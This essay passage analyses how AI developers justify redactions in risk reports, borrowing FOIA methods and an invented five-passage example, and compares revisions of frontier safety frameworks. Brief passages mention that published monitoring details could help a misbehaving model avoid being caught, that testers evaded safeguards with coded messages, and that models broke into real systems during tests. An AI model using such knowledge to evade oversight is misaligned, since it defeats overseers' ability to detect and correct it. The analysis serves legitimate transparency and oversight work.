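An ordinary requester also has little hope of getting officials punished for overclassifying. The order gives members of the public no right to sue for a violation. It allows penalties, including suspension and dismissal, for officials who knowingly, wilfully or negligently overclassify, but mostly leaves them to the agencies that did the classifying. Even Leonard, a former head of the oversight office, couldn't get anyone punished. In 2011 he formally asked the office to have officials punished for classifying an email that he believed contained no secrets, and it declined.

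California's SB 53 partly avoids this difficulty because its test is whether a redaction was "necessary to protect" one of the permitted interests. The attorney general can therefore argue from the text of the redacted passage without proving what the developer was thinking, but someone still has to obtain that text.

### Why honest officials withhold too much

Most of the people in these cases risked more by disclosing information than by withholding it, as does the over-cautious employee who redacts a system card. An official who leaks a real secret can go to prison.

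Suppose an official would suffer a loss of 100 for releasing something dangerous and a loss of 1 for withholding something harmless. If *p* is the chance that a document is dangerous, he does better to withhold it whenever 100*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, which means whenever *p* is above 1/101. He will therefore withhold documents he believes are 98 percent likely to be harmless, even if he has no wish to hide anything embarrassing. If the loss for withholding something harmless rose to 25, he would withhold only when the chance of danger exceeded 20 percent.

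Honest officials facing these penalties could therefore overclassify a great deal, so high estimates of overclassification are poor evidence of pretext. Their caution also gives cover to anyone who uses a security label to hide a mistake. Bayer's lawyers could plausibly describe their stamps as caution, and one congressman wondered aloud whether the company had simply over-interpreted the rules to stay out of trouble. Penalising only deliberate misuse would not change cautious officials' incentives, so that cover would remain. Requiring a separate reason for each withheld passage, as freedom-of-information courts often do, makes over-withholding slightly more work for everyone.

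### Where the comparison with AI developers fails

Apart from special cases such as classified information and export controls, no American law punishes an AI developer for publishing a dangerous passage in its own system card the way the maritime act could have punished Bayer. AI developers also have products to sell and competitors to beat, which the Air Force did not. I therefore expect fear of punishment to explain less of what AI developers withhold, and commercial interest to explain more.

 

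Government classification also involves many more people than AI redaction does. Millions have been able to create classified documents, and many of them copy a marking from an older document. A developer's redactions in a risk report probably pass through a handful of people, who look at each passage before publication. Habit is a weaker excuse for them, and a regulator could realistically ask who proposed each cut and why. For both reasons, neither the government's 50 percent nor any other figure above is a sound estimate of the share of AI redactions that are unjustified.

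Bayer is the closest parallel, because a private company chose the label, applied it to its own documents and benefited from it. But Bayer was under closer supervision than an AI developer is under SB 53. The Chemical Safety Board had Bayer's documents all along and was arguing only about what it could tell the public, while California's officials have no automatic right to see what a developer has blacked out. The developer's label is also weaker than Bayer's, because it does not bind anyone else. An outside tester who independently finds the same flaw in a filter can generally publish it, whereas Bresland feared for his job.

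These cases also came to light through events that may never happen to an AI developer. After the explosion in Institute, investigators with legal powers examined what had happened, and a congressional committee then obtained the company's internal documents. The families in *Reynolds* waited until the Air Force declassified its files, about half a century after the crash. Companies have no equivalent of declassification. SB 53 requires a developer to keep the redacted text for five years but doesn't require the developer to ever publish it. If nobody investigates a false hazard claim in that time, the developer could discard the text and the claim might never be exposed.

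## Testing whether the stated hazard explains the redaction

American judges have spent half a century checking agencies' reasons for secrecy against the documents themselves. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), in the U.S. Code's *Title 5 § 552*, lets anyone request records from federal agencies. An agency may withhold only what falls under one of nine exemptions, and if the requester sues, the agency has to prove that the exemption applies. The act doesn't cover AI companies. But a reviewer who can read a developer's full text, such as an Illinois auditor, can borrow the judges' methods, and they fit well with six questions about each redacted passage:

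1. What harm would publication cause, who would do it, and how would this text help them?
2. Is the information already public?
3. Has the developer given it to customers, investors or partners without safeguards?
4. Can the developer separate the dangerous detail from the finding?
5. Would a summary tell readers the finding?
6. When does the danger end?

If the developer can't answer the first question, "public safety" is the wrong label and the reviewer can stop there. The other questions test whether the answer is believable, how much text it justifies removing, and for how long. (METR used four criteria of its own when it reviewed Anthropic's redactions.)

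### Five redactions marked "public safety"

Suppose a developer publishes a risk report in July with five passages blacked out, all marked "public safety". The reviewer reads the originals:

1. "With the model's help, 12 of 20 volunteers completed the laboratory procedure. Without it, 5 of 20 did. Most of the gap came at one step, where the model advised them to..." (The volunteers used a harmless organism, but the same advice would work with a dangerous one.)
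2. "The model answered 71 percent of our private biology questions correctly. Specialists averaged 63 percent."
3. "Our data filter scores each document twice, using the settings below. It removed 0.6 percent of the training data, and the model did no worse at ordinary biology." The settings follow.
4. "A software update switched off our filter for biology requests on 3 March. We noticed on 19 March and restored it on 24 March."
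5. "In May we raised the score that triggers stronger safeguards from 65 to 80 percent on our private biology questions."

### A separate reason for each passage

The reviewer can't test a single reason given for five different redacted passages. Robert Vaughn, a law professor, had this problem when he asked for government reports on how federal agencies managed their staff. The Civil Service Commission refused, claiming three exemptions for the reports as a whole and offering little more than an official's opinion as support.

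In *Vaughn v. Rosen* (1973), Judge Wilkey recognized that Vaughn couldn't contest the withholding because he didn't know what was in the reports. Agencies also lost little by refusing, so they had a reason to claim the broadest possible grounds and leave the court to sort through hundreds of pages. Wilkey called it "preposterous" to claim that all the information was equally exempt on all three of the government's grounds. The court ordered the government to divide the documents into manageable parts and link each part to its own justification.

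The best-known kind of itemised justification is the Vaughn index. The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court that decided *Vaughn*, later explained that the index must list everything the agency withheld, even in part, and name the specific exemption for each item. The index doesn't have to reveal the secret, because an agency can usually describe a passage without quoting much of it. When there are thousands of redactions, some agencies define categories, explain each one once and print its code on the documents, according to FOIA Wiki's *Vaughn Indices*. FOIA also requires agencies to mark the exemption at the place of each deletion where technically feasible, unless the mark itself would do harm.

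Some weak claims become hard to defend when the developer tries to write the index. The entry for passage 4 would have to start with something like "the dates on which our filter was off, withheld because", which is hard to finish. But a developer can also write a plausible entry after the fact for a passage that it removed for some other reason. This is harder if the criteria are settled in advance, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* recommends to a developer whose framework promises, in a single sentence, to minimise information hazards and to protect commercially sensitive information.

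### How the text would help someone do harm

Since 2016, even when a FOIA exemption applies, an agency may withhold information only if it shows that it "reasonably foresees that disclosure would harm" an interest the exemption protects, or if another law forbids disclosure. Guidance from the Department of the Interior explains that some earlier administrations had already adopted this foreseeable-harm standard as policy. According to the appeals ruling reproduced in Hall Approved's *Jason Leopold v. DOJ*, the standard covers every exemption except the one for records that other statutes keep secret.

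The leading case on foreseeable harm arose from an FBI operation in 2007. A 15-year-old had emailed bomb threats to his school, and an agent posed as an Associated Press employee to get him to click on a link that installed tracking software. When news organisations later sought records about the tactic, the government withheld some of them, arguing that disclosure would discourage frank discussion inside the agencies.

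In *Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press v. Federal Bureau of Investigation* (2021), Judge Millett wrote that an agency must explain concretely how disclosure "would", rather than "could", do the claimed damage, and must link the damage to the specific information. Fear of embarrassment doesn't count. The FBI had written two general paragraphs to cover all its documents. One was a form listing the FBI's factual corrections to a draft report by the Justice Department's inspector general. The FBI said that releasing it would make employees afraid to share their "unrefined opinions", but the form contained facts.

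The appeals court rejected the government's case for withholding that form, some draft slides and drafts of the inspector general's report. It let the FBI withhold emails in which senior officials discussed how to respond to criticism of the tactic and whether to change it. Millett thought the context of the emails made the harm from releasing them clear, even though the FBI had explained it poorly.

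The ruling didn't lead directly to disclosure. In 2022 a district judge in the same litigation found that the government had sufficiently demonstrated harm, according to the Department of Justice's *The Reps. Comm. for Freedom of the Press v. FBI* (2022). Similarly, reviewers of AI reports should expect that demanding a specific harm will sometimes get them a better explanation but no new text.

In the invented report, the developer can explain specifically how passage 1 could help someone cause harm. Someone with a little training who tried to grow a dangerous organism could use the advice to get past the step where most unaided volunteers failed. For passage 2, the developer might say that attackers would choose this model because of its high score, but they could learn how capable it is by trying it, so the score adds little. The developer can't give a similar explanation for passage 5,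 because nobody could use a company's decision to change 65 to 80 to hurt anyone.

The data filter in passage 3 takes more thought because developers do give security reasons for withholding information about training data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores companies on how much they disclose, reports that Amazon cited the risk of data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful material where a developer is likely to collect it. For computing power and model design, Amazon cited both trade secrets and reverse engineering. But passage 3 doesn't name any sources, so a poisoner would learn nothing about where to plant text. It also doesn't list the topics that the filter removed. "Public safety" would be a fair label for such a list if outsiders could retrain this developer's model to put those topics back, but they can't.

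A reviewer shouldn't reject a redaction just because the harm is unlikely. If publishing a detail has a one-in-a-thousand chance of enabling an attack that kills 10,000 people, the expected loss is ten lives, which is reason enough to hide a detail that ordinary readers don't need. But the reviewer should insist on a specific account of how the text raises the risk. Otherwise, a developer could attach a tiny probability and an enormous death toll to anything it wanted to hide.

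People testing a stated hazard can think too narrowly about who might do the harm. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) advises developers to consider whether misbehaving AI systems could read their reports. A detailed description of how staff monitor a model might help a later model avoid being caught, even if it would be useless to a terrorist.

Experts often disagree about uplift, the added help that a model gives an attacker. If the model in passage 1 had made no difference, a gap at least as large as 12 against 5 would still occur by chance about 5 percent of the time. One specialist might think the advice removes the main obstacle for an amateur, while another might expect the amateur to fail at a later stage anyway. If qualified readers disagree like this, the reviewer should record the disagreement and treat the safety label as defensible.

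### Who already has the information

A reviewer checking whether something is public should look for the same information at the same level of detail. Textbooks describe the procedure in passage 1, but not the advice that enabled the volunteers to complete it. Half of passage 5 is already public, because the old 65 percent threshold appears in last year's safety framework.

Finding the redacted fact online doesn't rule out an attention hazard, since a risk report that repeats one of ten conflicting forum tips shows an attacker which one works. A reviewer can also miss the danger of combining facts that are harmless separately. Suppose four reports each reveal one digit of a four-digit door code. The first leaves 1,000 possible codes, the second 100, the third 10 and the fourth only one. American courts have accepted versions of this argument, known as the mosaic theory, from agencies that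 withhold small facts about intelligence work. But developers could use the argument to defend any redaction, so they should have to tell the reviewer privately what the other facts are and what someone could do with all of them.

The developer's own handling of the information is often better evidence. Here, its sales staff had put the 71 percent score in slides for drug companies, with no limit on who could see them. The company had also emailed the dates in passage 4 to business customers so they could check their own records. It's hard to believe the company thought either fact was dangerous.

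The developer had shown the filter settings in passage 3 to investors who had signed confidentiality agreements. Companies normally protect trade secrets this way, because the agreements stop investors from telling competitors. A company that feared the settings could help someone make a weapon would presumably also have asked why an investor needed to see them. Secrecy law also considers how an owner treats information. According to FOIA Wiki's *Exemption 4*, the Supreme Court held in 2019 that an agency can withhold a business's confidential information without showing that disclosure would harm the business competitively. The Court looked at whether the owner customarily and actually kept the information private. SB 53 is narrower because it protects only trade secrets, but neither rule would protect settings that a developer had posted in a public sales brochure.

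Reviewers shouldn't count every earlier disclosure against a developer. The laboratory that ran the test in passage 1 needed the procedure, and it kept the results under strict controls. Dangerous text also remains dangerous after a careless disclosure. If a salesman emails a dangerous recipe to a bank, the company should stop him from doing it again.

### Removing the detail and keeping the finding

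FOIA requires agencies to release "any reasonably segregable portion" of a record after they delete the exempt parts. Under that rule, the developer would have to publish most of passage 1:

> With the model's help, 12 of 20 volunteers completed the laboratory procedure. Without it, 5 of 20 did. Most of the gap came at one step. ██████ (Public safety: identifies the step and the model's advice about it.)

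A reader can now see that the model more than doubled the success rate, and an attacker gets no instructions. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) similarly suggests redacting sensitive information from the detailed transcripts of such tests when it is not core to the results, and restricting who can see the riskiest reports.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, written in consultation with 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society. Under the standard, a report should give typical or maximum scores, their uncertainty, the number of test runs and, where appropriate, a comparison with human performance. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, *STREAM* recommends that the developer give it to an independent third party, such as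 a government AI institute, and print that party's statement in the report.

The developer would therefore struggle to defend redacting passage 2, which contains an average score and a comparison with humans. Reports with such results were also common before the standard existed. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares the standard with three reports that companies had published that spring.

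Scores can still help an attacker in some cases. A table of results by topic would show him which of the model's answers to trust, and scores with and without safeguards would show how much he could gain by getting past them. An overall average reveals little about either. Some findings are also dangerous in themselves, such as the discovery that an attack everyone believed impossible works. Redacting the method wouldn't remove that danger, and the third-party statement is probably the best the public can get.

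If cutting isn't enough, the developer can summarise. To check the summary, the developer can show it to someone who hasn't read the passage, ask what she concludes, and compare her answer with what the full text supports. "The filter removed under 1 percent of the data without weakening ordinary biology" passes for passage 3. "The filter was briefly interrupted" fails for passage 4 because few people would guess that the interruption lasted three weeks. "We updated our threshold" fails for passage 5 because it omits the direction of the change.

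Readers can't tell from the summary of passage 2, "the model performed at about the level of specialists", that the model would have needed stronger safeguards under the old rule. The model scored 71 percent against the specialists' 63, and the old threshold was 65. Because the summary sounds fair as a comparison of the two scores, a reviewer who checks redactions one at a time might also miss this. Reviewers should therefore consider what the redactions hide together.

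### When the danger ends

Publishing Passage 4 would have been dangerous between 19 and 24 March, when the developer knew that the filter was off and announcing this would have invited people to exploit it. Once the filter was working again, the dates were useful mainly to customers and regulators, who could see from them that the company had taken 16 days to notice the problem. The safety label on the passage had therefore been out of date for months by July.

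Computer security has a longer history with this kind of secrecy. Companies once met reports of flaws in their products with hostility, and some still do. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) traces the case against secrecy to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. The paper accepts that hiding a well-built system may slow attackers down a little. Relying on secrecy is a problem because a malicious person can find an unpublished flaw independently, while other engineers don't learn to avoid the same mistake.

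Security researchers now commonly report a flaw privately to the company, give it time to fix the flaw, and then publish. Hall and colleagues call this coordinated vulnerability disclosure and say the right delay depends on the case. AI developers could do something similar with a broken filter. Charnock and colleagues report that government testers with access to unreleased versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards found several kinds of flaw, including ways to evade them with coded messages, and that these findings helped strengthen the safeguards. Charnock and colleagues can name the kinds of flaw without giving anyone a working attack.

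Security practice doesn't support publishing everything, though. Companies sometimes hire people to break into their own systems, and *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* points out that these companies rarely publish the resulting reports.

The comparison with software also fails for the advice in passage 1. A software company can repair its product, but a laboratory technique that works will keep working, so the developer can't honestly promise to publish the advice on a fixed date. It could promise to review the redaction every year and lift it if, for example, the advice has since become standard in textbooks.

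Reviewers can also trust a repair too quickly. The developer might have restored the filter on its own website while a partner was still running the faulty version. The cause of the failure would then still be sensitive, though the dates probably wouldn't be. And if people can download a model, the developer can't make them install a safer version.

### The results for the five passages

| | 1. Laboratory step | 2. Overall score | 3. Data filter | 4. Failure dates | 5. Changed threshold |
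|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific harm | Helps someone past a difficult step | Very little; attackers can try the model | Very little; names no sources or gaps | None since the repair | None |
| Already public | Procedure, but not the advice | No | No | No | Old figure only |
| Given out without safeguards | No | Yes, in sales slides | No; investors signed agreements | Yes, emailed to customers | No |
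| Detail separable from finding | Yes | The score is the finding | Yes | The dates are the finding | The change is the finding |
| Summary carries the finding | Yes | No | Yes | Only with the length of the failure | No |
| End of danger | Unknown; review yearly | No real danger | No real danger | 24 March | No danger |
| Correct label | "Public safety", for the advice only | None | "Trade secret", for the settings | None | None |

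The developer could still object to the result for passage 3. The exact settings might help someone get dangerous text past the filter and into the training data, so the passage is arguably a mixed-motive redaction. If so, the developer should give both reasons and explain the safety one. A reviewer who rejects "public safety" as a reason should still consider whether the settings are a genuine trade secret, because publishing them could cost the company a lot.

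Three of the five redactions have no valid ground. Over-caution could explain that, but the choice of passages is still suspicious. Two of the redacted passages, the score and the changed threshold, together show that the developer raised its limit above a score that would have triggered stronger safeguards under the old limit. The reviewer would have good reason to ask who proposed those two redactions.

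### Who should read the passage

FOIA lets a judge examine disputed records in private to decide whether the agency may withhold all or part of them. This is the most direct test of a secrecy claim, and the government refused it in *Reynolds*. But Wilkey warned that a judge reading alone gets no help from the side that wants disclosure, and can't be expected to study thousands of pages as closely as that side would. He suggested that trial courts could appoint a neutral special master to examine the documents and evaluate the claims.

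Reviewing a risk report with five redactions takes much less work than reviewing the files in *Vaughn*. The harder problem is the expertise it requires. A judge or auditor without scientific training might release a temperature in passage 1 because it looks harmless, or approve the whole redaction because of one frightening word. The reviewer needs a biologist for that passage, preferably one the developer doesn't pay, and should ask a second if the first is unsure. Someone who builds data filters would be more useful for passage 3, but that person can't work for a competitor. Passage 5 doesn't require a specialist.

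## Finding omitted results and weakened commitments in the public record

Readers without the full text can still work out part of what a redaction hides, because developers keep publishing new versions of the same documents. In the invented report, the developer blacked out its decision to raise a threshold from 65 to 80 percent. The old figure was in last year's framework, and if the new one appears in this year's, anyone who compares the two will find the change. Comparing versions also reveals changes and gaps that no redaction marks.

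### Comparing frameworks line by line

*Silent Revision* (September 2026), by Louis Yiven Zhu of the Oxford Internet Institute, is the first systematic attempt to measure such changes. Zhu collected 43 framework texts from the twelve developers that published a framework after a 2024 AI summit in Seoul, along with each developer's own account of its revisions, such as a changelog or an announcement. Only seven of the developers had published more than one labelled version, and Zhu traced twelve revisions by those seven.

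The unit of comparison is a commitment, meaning a statement in which the developer commits itself to a practice at any strength from "must" to "may". Zhu took each commitment in the older version and looked for its counterpart in the newer one. A change is material if it alters at least one of six things:

- the scope of the commitment;
- the threshold or event that triggers it;
- who has to act;
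- how strongly it binds the developer;
- what the developer will disclose;
- what follows from a given result.

Replacing "we will" with "we may" is a material change, but renumbering a section isn't. If a developer drops an item from a list that began with "including", Zhu counts the change as material, because the old text guaranteed that item. Dropping an item from a list that began with "for example" doesn't count as material.

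Zhu then asked what someone who read only the developer's account of the revision would learn. A change is announced if that reader would know that the commitment had changed and in which direction. It is partially announced if the account names the commitment or its general type but not what happened to it, and silent if the account omits it altogether. These are some of the changes Zhu found:

| Revision | Earlier commitment | Later version | Developer's account |
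|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Beta to 2 | "Continue to enable external research and government access" | Third-party evaluation at OpenAI's discretion | No mention (silent) |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | Keep a list of capabilities that may need stronger safeguards | No such commitment | No mention (silent) |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | Threshold if AI makes AI progress much faster than in 2020–2024, "e.g. 2x" | Much faster than "historical rates" | Thresholds "sharpened" (partial) |
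| Microsoft, 1 to 2026 | Discuss improvements every six months | At least every twelve months | "Adjusting the update cadence" (partial) |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | Do not release a high-risk model | Deploy it if safeguards lower the risk enough | States the change (announced) |
| xAI, December 2025 to June 2026 | Deploy only if the model is dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK | No number | None published |

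xAI published no account of any of its four revisions. The other eight revisions contained 392 material changes, of which developers announced 140, partially announced 134 and left out 118. The headline finding, that readers can't identify about two-thirds of material changes from the developer's own account, combines the last two groups (252 of 392, or 64 percent). If a partial announcement counts as disclosure, the figure falls to 30 percent. The unit matters too. When Zhu counted whole sections instead of single commitments, developers had failed to fully announce any change in 49 percent of the affected sections.

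A longer explanation doesn't seem to help. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 ran to more than 14,000 words and still omitted 27 of 86 material changes. A redline, a marked-up copy showing every insertion and deletion, works much better. Anthropic published one for its next revision, and it marked all five material changes, including two that a reader couldn't have identified from the company's prose summaries. But a redline doesn't show which edits matter or whether they loosen a commitment.

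Anyone who wants to repeat this exercise should save each framework on the day it appears. Zhu found nine files that developers had replaced without changing the version label, two of them with material differences. In one, Meta narrowed the range of models its framework covers by deleting the words "match or" from their description. Anthropic has withdrawn three earlier versions of a separate compliance framework, so readers can't check its published list of changes against them. The Midas Project, a nonprofit, keeps a public log of announced and unannounced edits to AI companies' policies.

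### How far to trust the two-thirds figure

Anthropic's model Claude did most of the coding, working from Zhu's written rules. Zhu then checked 244 of the 710 coded rows individually. Three fresh runs of the same model disagreed with at least one code on 249 rows, so Zhu reread those rows and had new copies of Claude recode them without seeing the earlier answers. Two other Claude models coded a sample of 50. No human except Zhu coded anything independently, which Zhu calls the study's most consequential limitation. Claude was also coding its own maker's documents, but there is no obvious sign of favouritism, since excluding Anthropic would lower the share of changes that loosen a commitment.

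The models mostly agreed on whether a change was material and on its direction. They agreed much less on whether the developer had announced it fully or only partly. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, the two other models scored about 0.6 against Zhu's codes, below the 0.667 that the scale's inventor sets as the minimum for even tentative conclusions.

The study's 95 percent intervals are 59 to 69 percent for the strict figure and 26 to 35 percent for the lenient one. These cover chance variation but not errors of judgement, which can be much larger. Before Zhu reread the disputed rows, the lenient figure was 53 percent. The strict figure moved only from 67 to 64 percent, because it includes both silent and partially announced changes. It is therefore more robust, but developers had at least hinted at more than half of the changes it counts.

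Of 306 changes to existing commitments, 230 (75 percent, with a margin of error from 70 to 80) weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Developers also added 173 new commitments. If each of those counted as a strengthening, the 75 percent would fall to about 48 percent. Whether a framework as a whole became weaker depends on how much the new commitments are worth, which a count doesn't measure.

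The changes that readers couldn't identify were also disproportionately weakenings. Developers failed to fully announce 70 percent of weakenings, compared with 52 percent of strengthenings. If every change were independent, a gap this large would arise by chance only about 2 percent of the time, but changes within one revision aren't independent, so the evidence is weaker than it would be if they were. Developers fully announced a smaller share of weakenings than strengthenings in seven of the eight revisions, although some of those seven had only two or four strengthenings to compare.

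On the lenient count, the skew nearly disappears. Developers left out 33 percent of weakenings altogether and 30 percent of strengthenings. So most of the skew comes from developers describing weakenings more vaguely than strengthenings.

When Google DeepMind (2025) announced its revision, it opened the list of key updates with a new threshold for models that manipulate people. It also said it had sharpened other thresholds, but didn't mention that it had removed the only number from one of them.

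Zhu warns against treating silence as concealment. Changelog writers may simply be proud of the new rules they worked on, or may summarise by theme and overlook individual sentences. Some loosening is also sensible, since a developer that could never relax a rule would have good reason not to adopt strict ones. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* also describes commitments that seem to have weakened without clear justification, but it gives Zhu only limited support because Zhu used some of its examples to calibrate the coding.

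There have been far too few revisions to tell whether SB 53's duty to justify material changes has helped. The strict figure was 60 percent in three revisions before the law took effect and 67 percent in five afterwards. A developer can also justify a revision in general terms without listing what it changed. Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change and its direction.

### Tests that vanish between system cards

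A reader can list the tests in a developer's last few system cards and look for any that no longer appear. *Silent Revision* uses a similar method but doesn't cover system cards. OpenAI's February 2025 card for GPT-4.5 reported persuasion tests, including whether the model could talk another model into handing over money. Its April 2025 card for o3 had no persuasion tests.

OpenAI had revised its framework a day before releasing o3, and it explained in the changelog that the framework no longer tracked persuasion as a risk. A reader who compared only the system cards might have suspected a hidden result, when OpenAI had openly narrowed what it promised to test. Still, the o3 card gave no way to tell whether the new model was more persuasive than the old one.

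Developers also retire tests that have become too easy. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's clearest evaluations no longer register gains in capability because its models already score near the top. That is a good reason to build a harder test, but a near-perfect score on a test of a dangerous skill is also cause for concern, so a reader should look for the final score as well as a reason for dropping the test.

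### What developers tell other audiences

Companies describe the same facts to investors, customers, journalists and legislators, and sometimes reveal more to one group than to another. For example, Sutskever told an interviewer that competition was a bigger reason than safety for withholding details about GPT-4.

What a company tells investors is worth checking because it can face a fraud claim for misleading them, so it has a reason to admit weaknesses that it might play down elsewhere. It also has a reason to boast, and a shareholder presentation that describes a supposedly dangerous method would undercut the claim that the method was withheld for safety, as the sales slides did in the invented report. A general warning that "our safeguards may fail" would not contradict the company's other statements, since companies routinely warn investors about things that never happen.

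Legislators can also get details by asking companies for them. After Anthropic's models had broken into real systems during security tests, Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, wrote to the company. His office summarised the company's answer in a follow-up letter, which said that the earliest incident happened in April 2026 and that Anthropic missed it for about three months. The company began reviewing its transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

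Those dates matter for Anthropic's next risk report, published on 14 August, in which the company argued that its monitoring would probably catch a seriously misbehaving model. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi objected that Anthropic had failed to notice the break-ins until events at OpenAI prompted a review. The objection is fair, but the monitoring may not have covered those tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published at the end of August, Anthropic said that the incidents had occurred in other organisations' test environments and that it had since extended its monitoring to most other internal use of its models as agents.

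### Eleven months without biological-weapon filters

The August report also contained a more damaging correction, about the classifiers Anthropic runs to detect and block requests for help with biological weapons. In a May 2025 report, Anthropic listed these real-time classifiers first among its safeguards for the models that needed stronger protection. But according to The Next Web, from that month until April 2026 the classifiers did not run on any traffic through the platforms where contractors rate and converse with its models.

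About 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors were responsible for vetting these people, and many vendors couldn't have screened out even the less capable attackers that Anthropic worries about. A setting meant only for internal use had turned off blocking and logging, so nobody reviewing flagged traffic would have seen anything wrong. Anthropic conceded that an attacker could probably have got a job at one of the vendors, for instance as a red-teamer, who deliberately tries to make a model misbehave.

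To look for misuse, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything the human users had typed. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk:

- 757 came from Anthropic's own teams;
- 378 came from deliberate red-teaming;
- 62 came from neither.

Staff read all 62 conversations in the last group and a random 30 of the red-teaming conversations. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have served either harmless or harmful purposes. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short.

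That check is reassuring about the 62 conversations and less so about the red-teaming ones. An attacker working as a red-teamer would have been hard to tell from colleagues whose job was to ask for dangerous things. If five of the 378 conversations had been an attacker's, a random sample of 30 would have missed all five about two times in three.

Anthropic published its February *Risk Report* (2026) while the filters were still off. The company now says it did not consider the contractor platforms as a source of risk at the time. It has raised its rating of the February risk from "very low" to "low" and thinks it more likely that there are "other, similar issues unknown to us". A reader in February couldn't have found this gap by comparing documents, because Anthropic had left the contractor platforms out of its analysis. The lesson is to check which users, products and locations an assurance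 covers before relying on it.

The August report is also worth comparing with Anthropic's earlier threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, which applied to a model that could "significantly help" certain attackers. The threshold now applies to a model that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The Next Web reports that Anthropic believes its models may give such attackers significant uplift but don't meet the new threshold. This raises the question of whether the models had already met the old threshold.

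### Developers also publish damaging facts

Anthropic published the contractor gap before any outsider had exposed it, and nobody could have found it in the public documents. That counts against the view that developers disclose only what flatters them. Anthropic says it wanted other developers to check for the same problem. Thezvi, who had been sceptical of risk reports, wrote that the company had revealed alarming things it did not have to disclose, and came away somewhat more positive, assuming Anthropic was not "silently omitting the worst of it".

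Readers can't verify that assumption. In the same report, Anthropic redacted one incident in full. It had given its model Mythos 5 access to internal documents and asked it to review a draft. According to the model's published review, the incident was among the most informative about whether Anthropic's models behave as intended, and the company could have described it in abstract terms. Anthropic called the review's criticisms fair. The contractor disclosure is good evidence that Anthropic will publish some embarrassing facts, but it doesn't show why Anthropic redacted this incident.

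The company was also open about the main change to its scaling policy in February 2026. Version 2.2 had committed Anthropic to pause training if a model's abilities outpaced its security, and in some circumstances to delete the model. In Version 3.0, Anthropic dropped both commitments and promised a delay only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic (2026) explained at length in its announcement that it was replacing commitments it might be unable to keep on its own with more realistic ones. Zhu therefore coded the removal of both commitments as announced.

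Anthropic's openness about the change didn't satisfy everyone who had depended on the old policy, but it let them see what they had lost and argue about it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi wrote that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. The same revision also contained the 27 changes that Anthropic didn't mention, so a developer can disclose a large retreat and still leave readers to find the smaller ones. Risk reports can also change after publication. METR (2026) published two versions of its review of one section of the February report because it expected Anthropic to revise the text.

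### Information that leaves no redaction mark

All these comparisons depend on the developer having written something down. Ezell and Bucknall, in *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development* (2025), drew on the history of the tobacco, pharmaceutical and chemical industries to identify four ways in which a company can obstruct the understanding of risk:

- **Generation:** it influences which research takes place and how.
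- **Visibility:** it controls who sees information, inside the company as well as outside.
- **Perceived credibility:** it shapes how people interpret evidence and whether they trust it.
- **Acknowledgement:** it avoids or limits its recognition of a risk.

Redaction is one way to control the visibility of a result, and it is unusual because it leaves a mark in the document. A developer can also leave the result out of a summary or restrict it to a small team. If the developer attacks the credibility of an outside study, the public can read the attack, but no text has been removed. If managers avoid acknowledging a risk, they may never write anything that a lawyer would want to redact.

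A test that was never run is the hardest omission to detect, because it leaves no result to redact, no hazard claim to dispute and no full text for an auditor to read. An outsider can look for gaps by comparing the developer's tests with its own framework, a reporting standard such as *STREAM* and the tests that rival developers publish. These comparisons can't show why a test is missing, since a small team may have run out of time. The missing contractor logs had the same effect, though as far as anyone knows nobody meant to hide anything.

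Strict rules on redaction could make this problem worse, because a developer that expects to have to explain a bad result may prefer not to run the test. Ezell and Bucknall set out seven types of policy response, including outside risk assessments and better protection for people who report risks. The most direct of these for a missing test is to require companies to run it.

### What whistleblowers can add, and what the law protects

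An employee may know that managers cancelled a test because they expected it to go badly, or that a lawyer proposed the "public safety" label. Comparing published documents could not establish either fact. Even an incomplete tip can give an attorney general a reason to investigate. Tips from outside the company can also help. The Next Web reports that one in April 2026 led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors had obtained access to models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview.

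In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, most of them from OpenAI, published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced AI*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them involved nothing illegal. SB 53 partly closes this gap. It protects covered employees who report violations, and also those who report with reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. It also requires large developers to give covered employees an anonymous way to report internally.

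The protection doesn't clearly cover reports about a cancelled test. If a large developer had promised the test in its framework, cancelling it might violate the act, and an employee could report that. If it hadn't, the employee would have to point to a specific danger, which is difficult when nobody has measured it. Contractors aren't covered, although they may be the ones who notice that a filter is off.

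SB 53 also protects employees only when they report to certain recipients, such as the attorney general, federal authorities and people within the company who can investigate. It doesn't protect an employee who goes to a journalist. Federal trade-secret law similarly gives immunity to someone who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law, but not to someone who publishes it. A whistleblower who stays within these rules can help an official obtain the text a company redacted, but the public may still not see it.

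Whistleblowers can also be wrong. A researcher who argued for publishing a result and lost may sincerely mistake colleagues' concern about a hazard for concealment, and most employees know only some of the facts. An official who receives a tip should treat it as a reason to get the full text and compare it with the hazard claim.

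## What outside reviewers learn from the unredacted text

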